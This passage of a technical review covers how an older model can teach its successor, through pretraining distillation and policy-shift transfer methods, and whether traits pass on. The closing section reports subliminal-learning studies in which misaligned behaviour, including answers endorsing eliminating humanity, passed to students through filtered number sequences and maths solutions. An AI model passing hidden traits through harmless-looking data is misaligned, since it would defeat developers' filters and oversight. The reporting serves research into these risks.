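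The 3.8B teacher improved the 8.0B student's out-of-distribution perplexity by 4.8%, about two-thirds as much as an identical 8.0B teacher did. Much of the smaller teacher's gain may therefore come from the general benefit of learning from a second model, rather than from knowledge that the older model had and its successor would have lacked.

### When a stronger teacher helps less

A stronger teacher sometimes improves a student less than a weaker one does, so a company that has only its previous model to learn from is not necessarily missing out on larger gains. In Lu and Liu's main results with teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher raised the 1.7B student's downstream accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8B teacher by 3.5% and the 8.0B teacher by 2.8%.

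Differences that small could easily be noise. The 1.7B teacher's lead over the 8.0B one shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4 with a single *α* for all three kinds of evaluation. The out-of-distribution results are somewhat stronger evidence. The gain from an 8.0B teacher rose to 8.9% as its training data grew to 100 billion tokens, then fell to 7.2% at 300 billion.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, that improving a teacher eventually makes its student worse, which they call the capacity gap. They ran a large set of experiments with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the KL divergence between the two models grew, which suggests that the teacher's predictions became harder for the student to match.

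*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral compared two teachers for pretraining a 14B model. Mistral Small 3.1 produced a better student than the larger and much more capable Mistral Medium 3. During post-training, however, the more capable model was the better teacher.

Mistral's teachers were both larger than the student, so its experiments didn't test a weaker teacher. Mistral found that pure distillation beat every mixture of the two losses it tried, which fits the pattern that distillation should get more weight when the teacher is strong.

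A successor that is larger than its teacher shouldn't run into the capacity gap. In Lu and Liu's main results, more training almost always made a smaller or same-sized teacher better for out-of-distribution text. A developer choosing among its older models should therefore generally prefer the best-trained one.

The older model's post-training may also be an advantage. Mistral compared the base version of Mistral Small 3.1 with its post-trained versions as teachers for pretraining a 3B model. The post-trained teachers gave clearly better results in maths and code but made almost no difference to general knowledge. An older model has usually been post-trained, so its successor might benefit in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this with a teacher smaller than its student.

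### Is the teacher worth its compute?

A previous-generation teacher needs no further training, but running it on the student's text still costs compute. Busbridge and colleagues count this cost as follows. Training a model on a token costs about three times as much as running it on that token, because the computation that updates the parameters costs about twice as much as making the prediction. The total is therefore roughly

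3 · *F*(student) · *D* + *F*(teacher) · *D*,

where *F* is the cost of running a model on one token and *D* is the number of tokens the student reads. Since *F* is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a 0.7B teacher adds about 0.7 / (3 × 1.7) = 14% to the cost of training a 1.7B student. An identical teacher adds 33%.

Lu and Liu's comparison gives this extra compute only to the distilled student. A fairer baseline would use the same amount to train on more text. We can roughly estimate how that baseline would perform from their models trained on 50 and 100 billion tokens, if we assume that equal proportional increases in data bring equal improvements.

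| Student and teacher (both trained on 50B tokens) | Extra compute | Measure | Change with the teacher | Estimated change from longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B student, 0.7B teacher | 14% | In-domain | −0.3% | +1.4% |
| | | Out-of-distribution | +1.6% | +2.1% |
| | | Downstream | +0.7% | +0.9% |
| 1.7B student, 1.7B teacher | 33% | In-domain | +1.0% | +3.2% |
| | | Out-of-distribution | +3.5% | +4.6% |
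| | | Downstream | +1.5% | +2.1% |
| 8.0B student, 3.8B teacher | 16% | In-domain | −0.6% | +2.3% |
| | | Out-of-distribution | +4.8% | +2.2% |
| | | Downstream | +1.8% | +0.7% |

For the 1.7B student, longer training looks better on every measure, even without counting the compute needed to find a good *α*. For the 8.0B student, the 3.8B teacher looks like the better use of compute for out-of-distribution text, and perhaps for the downstream benchmarks, but it makes in-domain prediction worse. The benchmark estimates are especially rough because the scores are so noisy.

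Busbridge and colleagues studied the same choice more systematically. They used their experimental results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it is trained on and its teacher's loss. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining always gives a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists, distillation can be more efficient, but only up to a certain amount of student compute, beyond which ordinary pretraining is at least as efficient. That amount rises with the size of the student, so distillation can help over a wider range of compute when the successor is large.

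However, their formula describes pure distillation, which is the worst way to use a weak teacher. It assumes that as the student and its data grow, the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A successor that would have overtaken its predecessor without distillation would eventually do worse by copying it. Busbridge and colleagues found that pure distillation did about as well as the best mixture in their tests, but Lu and Liu's results show that this isn't true of every teacher. So the formula probably underestimates what a weak teacher can do with a small *α*, and nobody has fitted an equivalent formula for that case.

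They also measured loss only on text like the training data. On that measure the two studies mostly agree, since Lu and Liu's smaller teachers worsened the student's in-domain perplexity whenever they had the same amount of training data as the student. The studies differ on whether a teacher's loss is enough to judge it by. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the teacher's loss predicted in-domain gains well, but smaller teachers trained on more text helped more with other kinds of text than their loss predicted.

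A teacher becomes more attractive when the developer is running out of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, and the supply of web text by about 3%. Once the text runs out, training for longer means repeating it, and in their experiments too much repetition made models worse. They instead used the extra compute for distillation. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models, averaged their predictions, and distilled the result into a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A previous-generation model might help in a similar way, but these experiments used only 200 million tokens of text.

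Nobody appears to have published a test of a smaller teacher near frontier scale. Of the students discussed here that had a smaller teacher, the one trained by Rawat and colleagues used the most compute, and the largest Llama 3 model used roughly 4,000 times as much. Mistral trained its models on one to three trillion tokens, but with stronger teachers. A developer considering an older model as a pretraining teacher would have to run its own trials at several sizes and compare each student with one that used the teacher's share of the compute to train on more text.

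## Can an older model's post-training gains be passed to its successor?

A larger model can take on much of what a smaller one gained from reinforcement learning, and then outperform it. Several methods published in 2026 achieve this. The most successful ones use the change that reinforcement learning made to the smaller model to guide the larger one, rather than training the larger model to copy the smaller one. The gains are much bigger than those from a weaker teacher in pretraining, but most of the experiments used small, closely related models.

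### The cost of repeating reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write many long answers for a verifier to mark, and larger models write more slowly. Park and colleagues found that, with an 8B model, writing the answers took 62% of the time in each training step. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Allspark* that even trying out a training recipe on a large model therefore takes a lot of compute.

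Feng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps on 32 GPUs, which took about 160 hours with a 1.5B model and about 320 hours with a 7B model.

### Matching the teacher on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation is the most direct way to reuse the older model. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

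*L* = E[ Σₜ KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ) ],

where *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the student's and teacher's distributions for token *t*, given the problem and everything the student has written so far. The average is over problems and the student's answers to them. To save computation, researchers often compare only the 16 or 32 most likely tokens.

A student that learns only from the teacher's answers gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation corrects the student on text it produces itself. The teacher doesn't have to generate any text, so the method adds little compute. Park and colleagues found that on-policy distillation with a 4B teacher took only 7% longer per step than reinforcement learning alone.

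The method works well when the student starts far below its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the 4B teacher averaged 48.8 on four sets of competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning. The 8B student started at 17.0 and reached 46.5 after distillation.

On-policy distillation can harm a student that is already better than its teacher. The loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, which a larger student usually has the capacity to do. Feng and colleagues showed this with R1-Distill-7B, a DeepSeek reasoning model that scored 56.7 on AIME 2024. After they trained it to match JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3, its score fell to about 50.

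### The policy shift as a hidden reward

A teacher's final behaviour combines what it learned in reinforcement learning with the limitations of a small model. Feng and colleagues separate the two by comparing the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities for its possible outputs are called its policy. Let π₀ be the teacher's policy before reinforcement learning and π₁ its policy afterwards. The policy shift for an answer *y* to a problem *x* is

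Δ(*y* | *x*) = log π₁(*y* | *x*) − log π₀(*y* | *x*).

The shift in log-probability is positive for answers that reinforcement learning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the shift also gives a separate score for each token.

Under certain assumptions, the policy shift reveals the reward that produced it. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the average reward *r*, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

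E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a policy that multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that problem add up to 1. Solving this equation for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives

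*β* log *Z*(*x*) − *β* KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best possible policy, and taking logarithms of its definition gives

log(π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) = *r*(*x*, *y*)/*β* − log *Z*(*x*).

The left side is the policy shift of a perfectly trained teacher. The right side is the reward, apart from a scale (1/*β*) and a constant that is the same for every answer to a given problem. Neither changes how the answers to that problem rank, so a developer with both checkpoints can recover the reward's ranking without running the verifier again.

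The student can then use the shift as its own reward, with a penalty of strength *γ* for moving away from its own starting policy π_S. By the same algebra, its best policy is proportional to

π_S(*y* | *x*) · (π₁(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))^(1/*γ*).

The student keeps its own preferences and multiplies them by the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher.

Suppose a model has reached a tentative answer and its next token can only be "Check" or "Done". The small model initially gives each a probability of 50%. "Check" earns a reward of 1 and "Done" earns 0, and *β* is about 0.72, so exp(1/*β*) is about 4. Training therefore quadruples the odds of "Check", raising its probability to 80% and lowering that of "Done" to 20%. The log-probability of "Check" shifts by log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 and that of "Done" by log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. These shifts differ by 1.39, which is the difference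 in reward divided by *β*.

A larger student is already better than the small teacher and gives "Check" 90%. Matching the teacher would lower that to 80%. Applying the teacher's shift with *γ* = 1 improves the student instead. The weights become 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 for "Check" and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for "Done", so "Check" rises to 97%.

The teacher's shift can also be wrong for the student, because a small model may learn habits that only a small model needs. Park and colleagues give a mild example from an AIME 2025 problem. The student could write the total, 2016, immediately, but the teacher's shift favoured working out an intermediate sum first. Both methods gave the right answer.

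The derivation is also idealised. It needs a penalty in the teacher's training, but Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs, and so did Yu and colleagues for their teachers. With *β* at zero, the formula divides by zero. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation as motivation but doesn't assume that a real training run reaches the ideal policy. Support for policy shifts therefore comes mainly from experiments.

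### Direct-OPD: using the shift as a reward

Feng and colleagues call their method Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD. It works as follows:

1. The student writes four answers to each problem, each cut off at 2,048 tokens.
2. At every position, both teacher checkpoints score the student's 16 most likely next tokens. The difference between their log-probabilities is each token's reward.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It gives more weight to tokens that the student already considers likely.
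4. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting policy. The penalty's strength rises by 1% after a batch with a positive average reward and falls by 1% after a negative one, within fixed limits.

The method also departs from the derivation by crediting each token only with its own shift and ignoring its effect on later tokens. The table shows the results with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, which scored 28.5 and 24.0 before reinforcement learning.

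| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (JustRL-1.5B) | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B, the student that got worse when it matched this teacher, gained 6.4 points on AIME 2024. That is only about two of the test's 30 problems, but all three students improved in both years, including the two that started above their teacher. This is the best evidence that a weaker model's reinforcement learning can help a model that is already better at the same task.

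Feng and colleagues also compared two ways of improving R1-Distill-7B. The first was reinforcement learning on the 7B model itself, and the second was reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model followed by Direct-OPD. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the second gave better results. It also used about half the computing time, because the transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. That figure leaves out training the teacher, which is reasonable if the developer already has a post-trained older model and has kept its earlier checkpoint.

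Direct-OPD needs careful tuning. After 40 training steps, students trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens scored 45.6, while those limited to 2,000 scored 48.8. This may be because small models give unreliable probabilities late in a long answer that they would not have written themselves. The best penalty varied between pairs of models, and a higher average reward did not reliably mean better accuracy, so a developer would still need some problems with known answers to choose the settings.

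### W2S-OPD: building a better teacher

Yu and colleagues use the shift to construct a new teacher, then apply ordinary on-policy distillation. They call the method W2S-OPD, for weak-to-strong on-policy distillation. At each token, it takes the raw scores *z* from three frozen models: a copy of the student before training (*z*_S), and the small model before (*z*₀) and after (*z*₁) reinforcement learning. The combined scores are

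*z*_S + *κ*(*z*₁ − *z*₀),

where *κ* controls the strength of the shift. Converting these scores to probabilities gives what Yu and colleagues call a proxy teacher, and the student learns to match it on its own answers.

In the two-token example, with *κ* = 1, the proxy teacher gives "Check" 97%, which is also the ideal result of Direct-OPD with *γ* = 1. Considering one token at a time, the two methods have the same target distribution whenever *κ* = 1/*γ*. W2S-OPD calculates this distribution explicitly, whereas Direct-OPD moves towards it through rewards, adjusting the penalty as it goes.

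With the 4B mathematics teacher described above, W2S-OPD raised the 8B student's score from 17.0 to 51.8, which was 5.3 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation and 3.0 points above the teacher. On programming, the student improved only from 57.6 to 60.9 and remained below the teacher's 61.5. Each training step took 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation because three frozen models had to score the student's text.

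The two small models don't have to be before-and-after checkpoints. Yu and colleagues also subtracted the scores of a 0.6B model from those of a 4B model, without giving either any extra training. The 8B student's mathematics average rose from 17.0 to 23.0, even though both small models were worse than the student. In another version, they used the same 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one, and the student reached 18.4.

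An older model's post-training seems to be more useful to its successor than its size advantage over a still smaller model. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested nine pairs of small models with Qwen3-8B as the student. The student gained between 9.8 and 32.2 points when the stronger model of the pair had been through reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning for the task. It gained much less from four pairs that differed only in size.

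Wu and colleagues also found that a shift that helps one student may not help another. The size of the gap between the models' predictions did not indicate which students would benefit, so a developer would have to try the shift on each student to find out.

### OPRD: letting a verifier choose the direction

Both methods above use the shift as a goal, so the student can learn only from changes that the small model managed to make. Park and colleagues designed On-Policy Reverse Distillation, or OPRD, to avoid this limit. The student goes through reinforcement learning of its own, and the shift only changes the size of some of its updates:

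1. The student writes eight answers to each problem, and a verifier marks them. If two of the eight are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
2. These values determine an update to the student's raw scores at every token. Tokens in right answers become more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely.
3. Both teacher checkpoints score the student's text. OPRD keeps the direction of the difference between their scores and discards its size.
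4. OPRD splits the student's update into a part along the teacher's direction and a part at right angles to it. It usually multiplies the part along the teacher's direction by 1.5 and leaves the other part alone.

For example, suppose an update has a component of 3 along the teacher's direction and 4 at right angles to it. OPRD increases the 3 to 4.5 and leaves the 4 unchanged. If the verifier's results push the student against the teacher's direction, OPRD changes −3 to −4.5, so the student moves away from the teacher faster. OPRD doesn't add an update if the verifier's results produce none.

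Park and colleagues found that they needed to amplify both the updates that agreed with the teacher and those that disagreed. With only the agreeing updates amplified, the student improved quickly and then declined as its answers grew towards the length limit. Amplifying only the disagreeing updates made its performance collapse to near zero. OPRD therefore amplifies agreement from the start and phases in disagreement over the first 30 to 75 updates, when a weak student's rare successes are still a poor guide.

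In these results, each teacher was smaller than its student. "RL alone" means reinforcement learning with a verifier and no teacher.

| Task | Teacher | Student at start | RL alone | On-policy distillation | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.66 | 25.98 | 39.38 | 39.44 | 51.91 |
| Logic and arithmetic puzzles | 44.65 | 5.04 | 41.81 | 42.83 | 55.18 |
| Programming | 38.15 | 27.71 | 35.76 | 38.46 | 40.13 |
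| Visual tool use | 67.74 | 54.83 | 64.35 | 65.57 | 67.50 |

OPRD can also train one student from several specialists. An 8B student taught by four 4B puzzle specialists averaged 58.77, compared with 47.68 for reinforcement learning on the same mixture of puzzles.

OPRD saves training time by needing fewer updates, though the student still has to write long answers for the verifier, which is the compute-heavy part of reinforcement learning (RL). Park and colleagues report that OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than RL alone, while each step took 12% longer. That works out at roughly 25–63% less training time, not counting the compute used for the teacher.

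### Which methods need a verifier

| Method | How it uses the older model | Verifier needed during transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Its probabilities are the target | No |
| Direct-OPD | Its shift is the reward | No |
| W2S-OPD | Its shift, added to the student's starting model, makes the target | No |
| OPRD | Its shift rescales the student's updates | Yes |

A developer could use Direct-OPD or W2S-OPD on problems that have no checkable answers, as long as the older model's shift is still meaningful there. But the main experiments with both methods used teachers that had learned from checkable answers, which affects what we can conclude from them about human oversight.

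OPRD depends on a verifier, which is a weakness when problems are very hard. If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same mark, so the update is zero and there is nothing for the teacher's direction to amplify. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7B student that rarely produced a valid answer to "knights and knaves" puzzles. OPRD stayed below 20%, while on-policy distillation from an 8B teacher reached 40.5%. A larger student is less likely to fail so completely, but it could happen on problems at the limit of its ability. Park and colleagues suggest a short period of ordinary distillation before OPRD.

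### How much of OPRD's lead is real

OPRD's 12.5-point lead over RL alone in mathematics partly reflects how quickly it learns. Most scores for trained students are averages over five checkpoints (in mathematics, at 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 updates), so a method that learns quickly gets a higher average even if a slower one eventually catches up. The averages can also understate a student's final score. In visual tool use, OPRD's average was just below the teacher's score of 67.74, but its final checkpoint scored 70.03.

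The mathematics gain also varied across the four tests. On AIME 2024, OPRD averaged 66.92 and RL alone averaged 46.63. On OlympiadBench, OPRD scored 53.26 and RL alone scored 52.52.

The Qwen3 models in the mathematics experiment already had a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Park and colleagues turned it off, but they acknowledge that training a model to write longer answers may bring some of that ability back, in which case the student would be recovering a skill it already had. When they repeated the experiment with base models, which are less prone to this, OPRD still clearly beat RL alone, averaging 24.34 to 20.88, but its lead was 3.5 points instead of 12.5. The same concern applies to the mathematics results of Yu and colleagues, whose student was also Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off.

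Every student in the main OPRD experiments also started out weaker than its teacher. For mathematics and the puzzles, Park and colleagues deliberately chose teacher checkpoints that were better than the untrained student but worse than the student would become through RL alone. This setup is realistic for a successor that has not yet been post-trained, but it doesn't test whether OPRD helps a successor that is already ahead of its teacher, as Direct-OPD did with R1-Distill-7B.

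A student could still outscore its teacher, however. In one experiment, a teacher that solved 29% of "knights and knaves" puzzles helped its student reach about 88%, well above what RL alone achieved. Better-trained teachers generally made students learn faster.

The teacher and "successor" also came from the same generation of models. Park and colleagues considered using Qwen2.5 models to teach Qwen3 ones, but dropped the idea because their Qwen2.5 teachers scored only about 14% on AIME 2024 and training better ones would have taken too long. The Qwen3 models may also be unusually good at learning from one another. Yu and colleagues note that Qwen's developers distilled a much larger model into smaller ones such as the 8B, so the teacher and student may both have been trained by the same larger model.

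### Conflicting comparisons

Park and colleagues compared OPRD with the other methods on AIME 2024 and two kinds of puzzle. These are the averages:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| OPRD | 60.81 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts with the teacher's answers | 54.21 |
| W2S-OPD | 49.22 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers | 48.64 |
| On-policy distillation | 45.67 |
| RL alone | 45.44 |
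| Direct-OPD | 37.81 |
| Self-distillation, with the teacher's correct answer as a hint | 21.69 |

This comparison comes from the OPRD paper itself, which took the settings for Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD from their original papers and acknowledges that both methods are sensitive to the strength of the shift. S2L-PO, a simpler method, came second. In S2L-PO, the teacher writes the answers at first and the student gradually takes over. A developer with a verifier should probably try it before anything more elaborate.

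Direct-OPD's low score, which put it behind ordinary on-policy distillation, conflicts with later results from Hou and colleagues. They reran it with a 4B Qwen3 teacher and three larger students, and it beat on-policy distillation every time in both mathematics and programming. With an 8B student, for example, Direct-OPD averaged 53.96 in mathematics and on-policy distillation averaged 51.04.

Two differences could explain the conflict. Hou and colleagues trained their teacher for 1,200 steps, compared with 75 or 105 for the teachers in the OPRD comparison, so its shift may have been more informative. They also reported each student's best checkpoint, as judged by AIME 2024, instead of an average that included early checkpoints. This slightly inflates their scores, since AIME 2024 was one of the seven mathematics tests. They were not neutral either, because they were promoting an improved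 version of Direct-OPD. The safest conclusion is that Direct-OPD can work well but is easy to set up badly, and that OPRD's lead over it needs independent confirmation.

Hou and colleagues improve on Direct-OPD with Waypoint-OPD, which adds a third checkpoint from halfway through the teacher's training. Reinforcement learning can push a preference one way early and reverse it later, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints hides this. Waypoint-OPD applies the shift in full where the early and late changes agree, weakens it where they agree only partly, and drops it where they conflict. This raised the mathematics averages by 1.6 to 2.2 points over Direct-OPD, which suggests that some of the shift is unhelpful. The 8B student then matched its teacher (56.14 against 56.13), and the 14B student beat it by 3.1 points.

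### Passing gains on through text

All three shift-based methods need the older model and its successor to have matching vocabularies. Liang and colleagues avoid this requirement by having the models exchange ordinary text. In their method, Allspark, a small teacher and a frozen copy of itself take turns extending a line of reasoning, and the copy gives the final answer. Reinforcement learning trains the teacher to write the reasoning that most helps the copy. A larger model then replaces the copy without additional training.

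Allspark has worked with much larger models than the other methods have. Liang and colleagues trained Inkling-Small, a 276-billion-parameter model, and paired it with the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 96 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The pair's best accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 78.1% for Inkling alone. Inkling-Small also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a model from a different developer, by 11.5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the procedure, because the paired models were prompted for a final answer even when their reasoning ran out of space, while models working alone had to finish without a prompt.

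An existing older model would not be ready to act as the teacher. When Liang and colleagues paired a 4B student with a 1.7B teacher that had been through ordinary reinforcement learning, the student's mathematics score fell from 96.9% to 89.8%. The score was 96.1% when the teacher had been trained with Allspark. The developer also has to keep running both models, because the successor's parameters never change.

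### Style and habits

Park and colleagues tested whether their 8B students had begun to write like the 4B teacher. They collected 16 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and measured 101 features of style, such as sentence length and the frequency of connecting words, pronouns and punctuation marks. They compared each student with the teacher and with an 8B model trained by RL alone.

The on-policy distillation student moved towards the teacher. Its score went from +0.14 after 30 updates to −0.19 after 150, where positive scores are closer to the RL-only model and negative scores are closer to the teacher. The OPRD student moved towards the RL-only model, from +0.32 to +0.45. By the end, in all five categories of style, the on-policy distillation student was closer to the teacher and the OPRD student was closer to the RL-only model.

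This is good evidence that matching a teacher passes on its style along with its skill. The OPRD result is less surprising, since OPRD is reinforcement learning with rescaled updates and both 8B models started from the same checkpoint. The analysis covered only mathematics answers and didn't include students trained with Direct-OPD or W2S-OPD. Those methods might be more likely to pass on side effects of the teacher's training, because they treat the whole shift as desirable. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) describes a related trade-off in experiments where the teacher is an over-trained copy of the student. A fixed shift keeps pushing the student after it has caught up with the teacher, which makes the student more likely to overtake the teacher but also moves it further from its starting policy.

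OPRD can pass on an unhelpful habit too. Park and colleagues prove that their rescaling never turns a zero update into a non-zero one, but the proof covers only the raw scores for a single answer. A network's parameters affect many answers at once, so updates that would have cancelled out may not do so after rescaling. The teacher can therefore still influence the outcome of training.

On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, reinforcement learning (RL) had made the teacher's answers much shorter, so its shift strongly favoured brevity. The student's answers shrank quickly and its accuracy stalled at 52.5%, lower than with RL alone. When Park and colleagues instead measured the shift from a later checkpoint, after the teacher's answers had already become short, the student reached 89.5%. They could make this correction because answer length is easy to measure, but they have no general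 way to separate a teacher's useful changes from its incidental ones.

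## Which of the teacher's traits and values does the successor inherit?

A successor can inherit much of its teacher's visible behaviour, and sometimes traits that nobody meant to pass on. Unintended traits pass most easily when both models were trained from the same base model, or when the successor learns to match the teacher's token probabilities and not just its text. The experiments measure how models answer, so they provide little evidence about whether a successor inherits values in any deeper sense.

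A student can pick up three things from its teacher. The first is skill, such as solving equations, which this report has covered so far. The second is visible behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or answering politely. Developers usually want to keep this, although Park and colleagues found that matching a teacher's probabilities can also pass on its writing style. The third is any trait the developer didn't intend to pass on and may not know about, such as a political bias or a tendency to deceive.

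### Passing on helpfulness

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used a small model's policy shift to make a larger model more helpful. They first trained a 1.5B Qwen2 model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They then trained a 7B Qwen2 model to change in the same way. For an answer *y* with |*y*| tokens, let Δ_T be the change that DPO made to the small model's log-probability, and Δ_S the change in the student's log-probability since its training began. The loss is

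*L* = E[ (*γ*Δ_S − Δ_T)² / |*y*| ].

The answers come from an existing dataset, so neither model has to generate text during training. The loss is zero when Δ_S = Δ_T/*γ*, so with a *γ* below 1 the student must change more than the teacher did. If DPO doubled the small teacher's probability of an answer, a *γ* of 0.5 means the student's probability must quadruple.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred the 7B model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. "Base" is the 7B base model after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and "Instruct" is the chat version that Qwen's developers released.

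| Student and test | Before | DPO on the 7B model itself | Using the small model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Arena-Hard | 5.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5% | 14.1% | 26.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.7% | 32.1% | 47.0% |

The AlpacaEval figures correct for the length of the answers, so the student didn't win just by writing more.

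Zhu and colleagues say that the larger model amplified the small one's alignment. On Arena-Hard, measured by the odds of winning, this is true of the base models but not the Instruct models. DPO raised the small Instruct model's win rate by only 1.6 points, from 2.4% to 4.0%, while the larger student gained 9.9 points. But a point is much harder to gain when the win rate is near zero, and the small model's odds improved by a factor of 1.7, compared with 1.5 for the student. With the base models, the odds improved by a factor of about 3 for the small model and about 7 for the student.

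They don't explain the effect. Some of it may come from *γ*, because they used a value of 0.1 in a related experiment on dialogue and found that values below 1 worked best. It is harder to explain why a 0.5B model that had gained nothing measurable from DPO still raised the 7B Instruct model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard. Perhaps the small model had learned the right changes but was too weak to benefit from them, or perhaps some of the gain has little to do with the teacher's alignment.

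### Safety, fairness and honesty

Developers use "alignment" to mean more than helpfulness, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the loss without considering safety or honesty. They did run TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The Instruct student's score rose from 41.0 to 47.0, even though the 1.5B Instruct model scored only 28.5. This is encouraging, but a model that knows a popular belief is false can still deceive its users about something else.

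*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) reports an early test of safety, using models that were already old. The smallest GPT-2 model taught the next size up to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The teacher scored 72.5% and the student 75.0%, while the same student model trained on correct labels scored 86.3%, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.18. Combining the votes of several teachers made almost no difference.

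The teacher's text had an average toxicity score of 0.259, compared with 0.222 for the student's and 0.200 for the strong ceiling's (lower is better). By the usual formula, the student closed 63% of the gap between the teacher and the strong ceiling. Ye and colleagues give the performance gap recovered (PGR) as 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. The student also did better than its teacher at judging whether passages from privacy policies were relevant to a question, though this is a skill rather than a value.

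A model can also recognise an unsafe request without refusing it. We can't infer much from any of these results about a modern chat model's refusals.

*Generalizing Trust* (2025) tested a wider set of properties. Fairness, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and reliability on unfamiliar data all carried over better when the researchers trained both the teacher and the student for the property. Privacy showed no sign of carrying over, possibly because it depends on what a model reveals about its own training examples, and a student can memorise new examples however well its teacher protects privacy. A developer should therefore train the successor for these properties directly rather than rely on the older model's labels.

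### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

Those experiments all tried to pass on something desirable. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a student can also acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They call this subliminal learning. In their main experiment:

1. They instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
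2. The teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences.
3. A filter removed any continuation that contained more than numbers, spaces and basic punctuation, and the researchers kept a random 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

The model named owls 12% of the time before training on the teacher's numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a copy with no instruction had no such effect, so the cause was something specific to this teacher's numbers.

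Harmful traits passed to the student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. Earlier research had shown that this training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. This teacher then wrote number sequences, from which the researchers also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of harmless questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

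A third version comes closer to what developers do. The badly behaved teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that had the right answer and that a judge model rated as harmless. This filter discarded 56% of the solutions, but the student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers endorsed eliminating humanity. A developer who uses a verifier to select an older model's solutions applies a weaker filter than this one.

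The student probably doesn't pick up these traits from hidden references to owls or violence in the data. Its preferences didn't change when Cloud and colleagues put the owl teacher's numbers in its prompt instead of training it on them. A model asked to identify the trait from the data also did no better than chance.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its output on number tasks is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *b* by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student that starts from the original *a* and *b* is then trained to match only the teacher's number output. Gradient descent raises both parameters by 0.5, because both affect that output equally. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 0.5, half as much as the teacher's, even though its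 training data contained nothing about owls.

In a model that started from different parameters, the same numbers would have different effects. For example, if its liking for owls equalled *a* − *b*, raising both by 0.5 would leave that liking unchanged.

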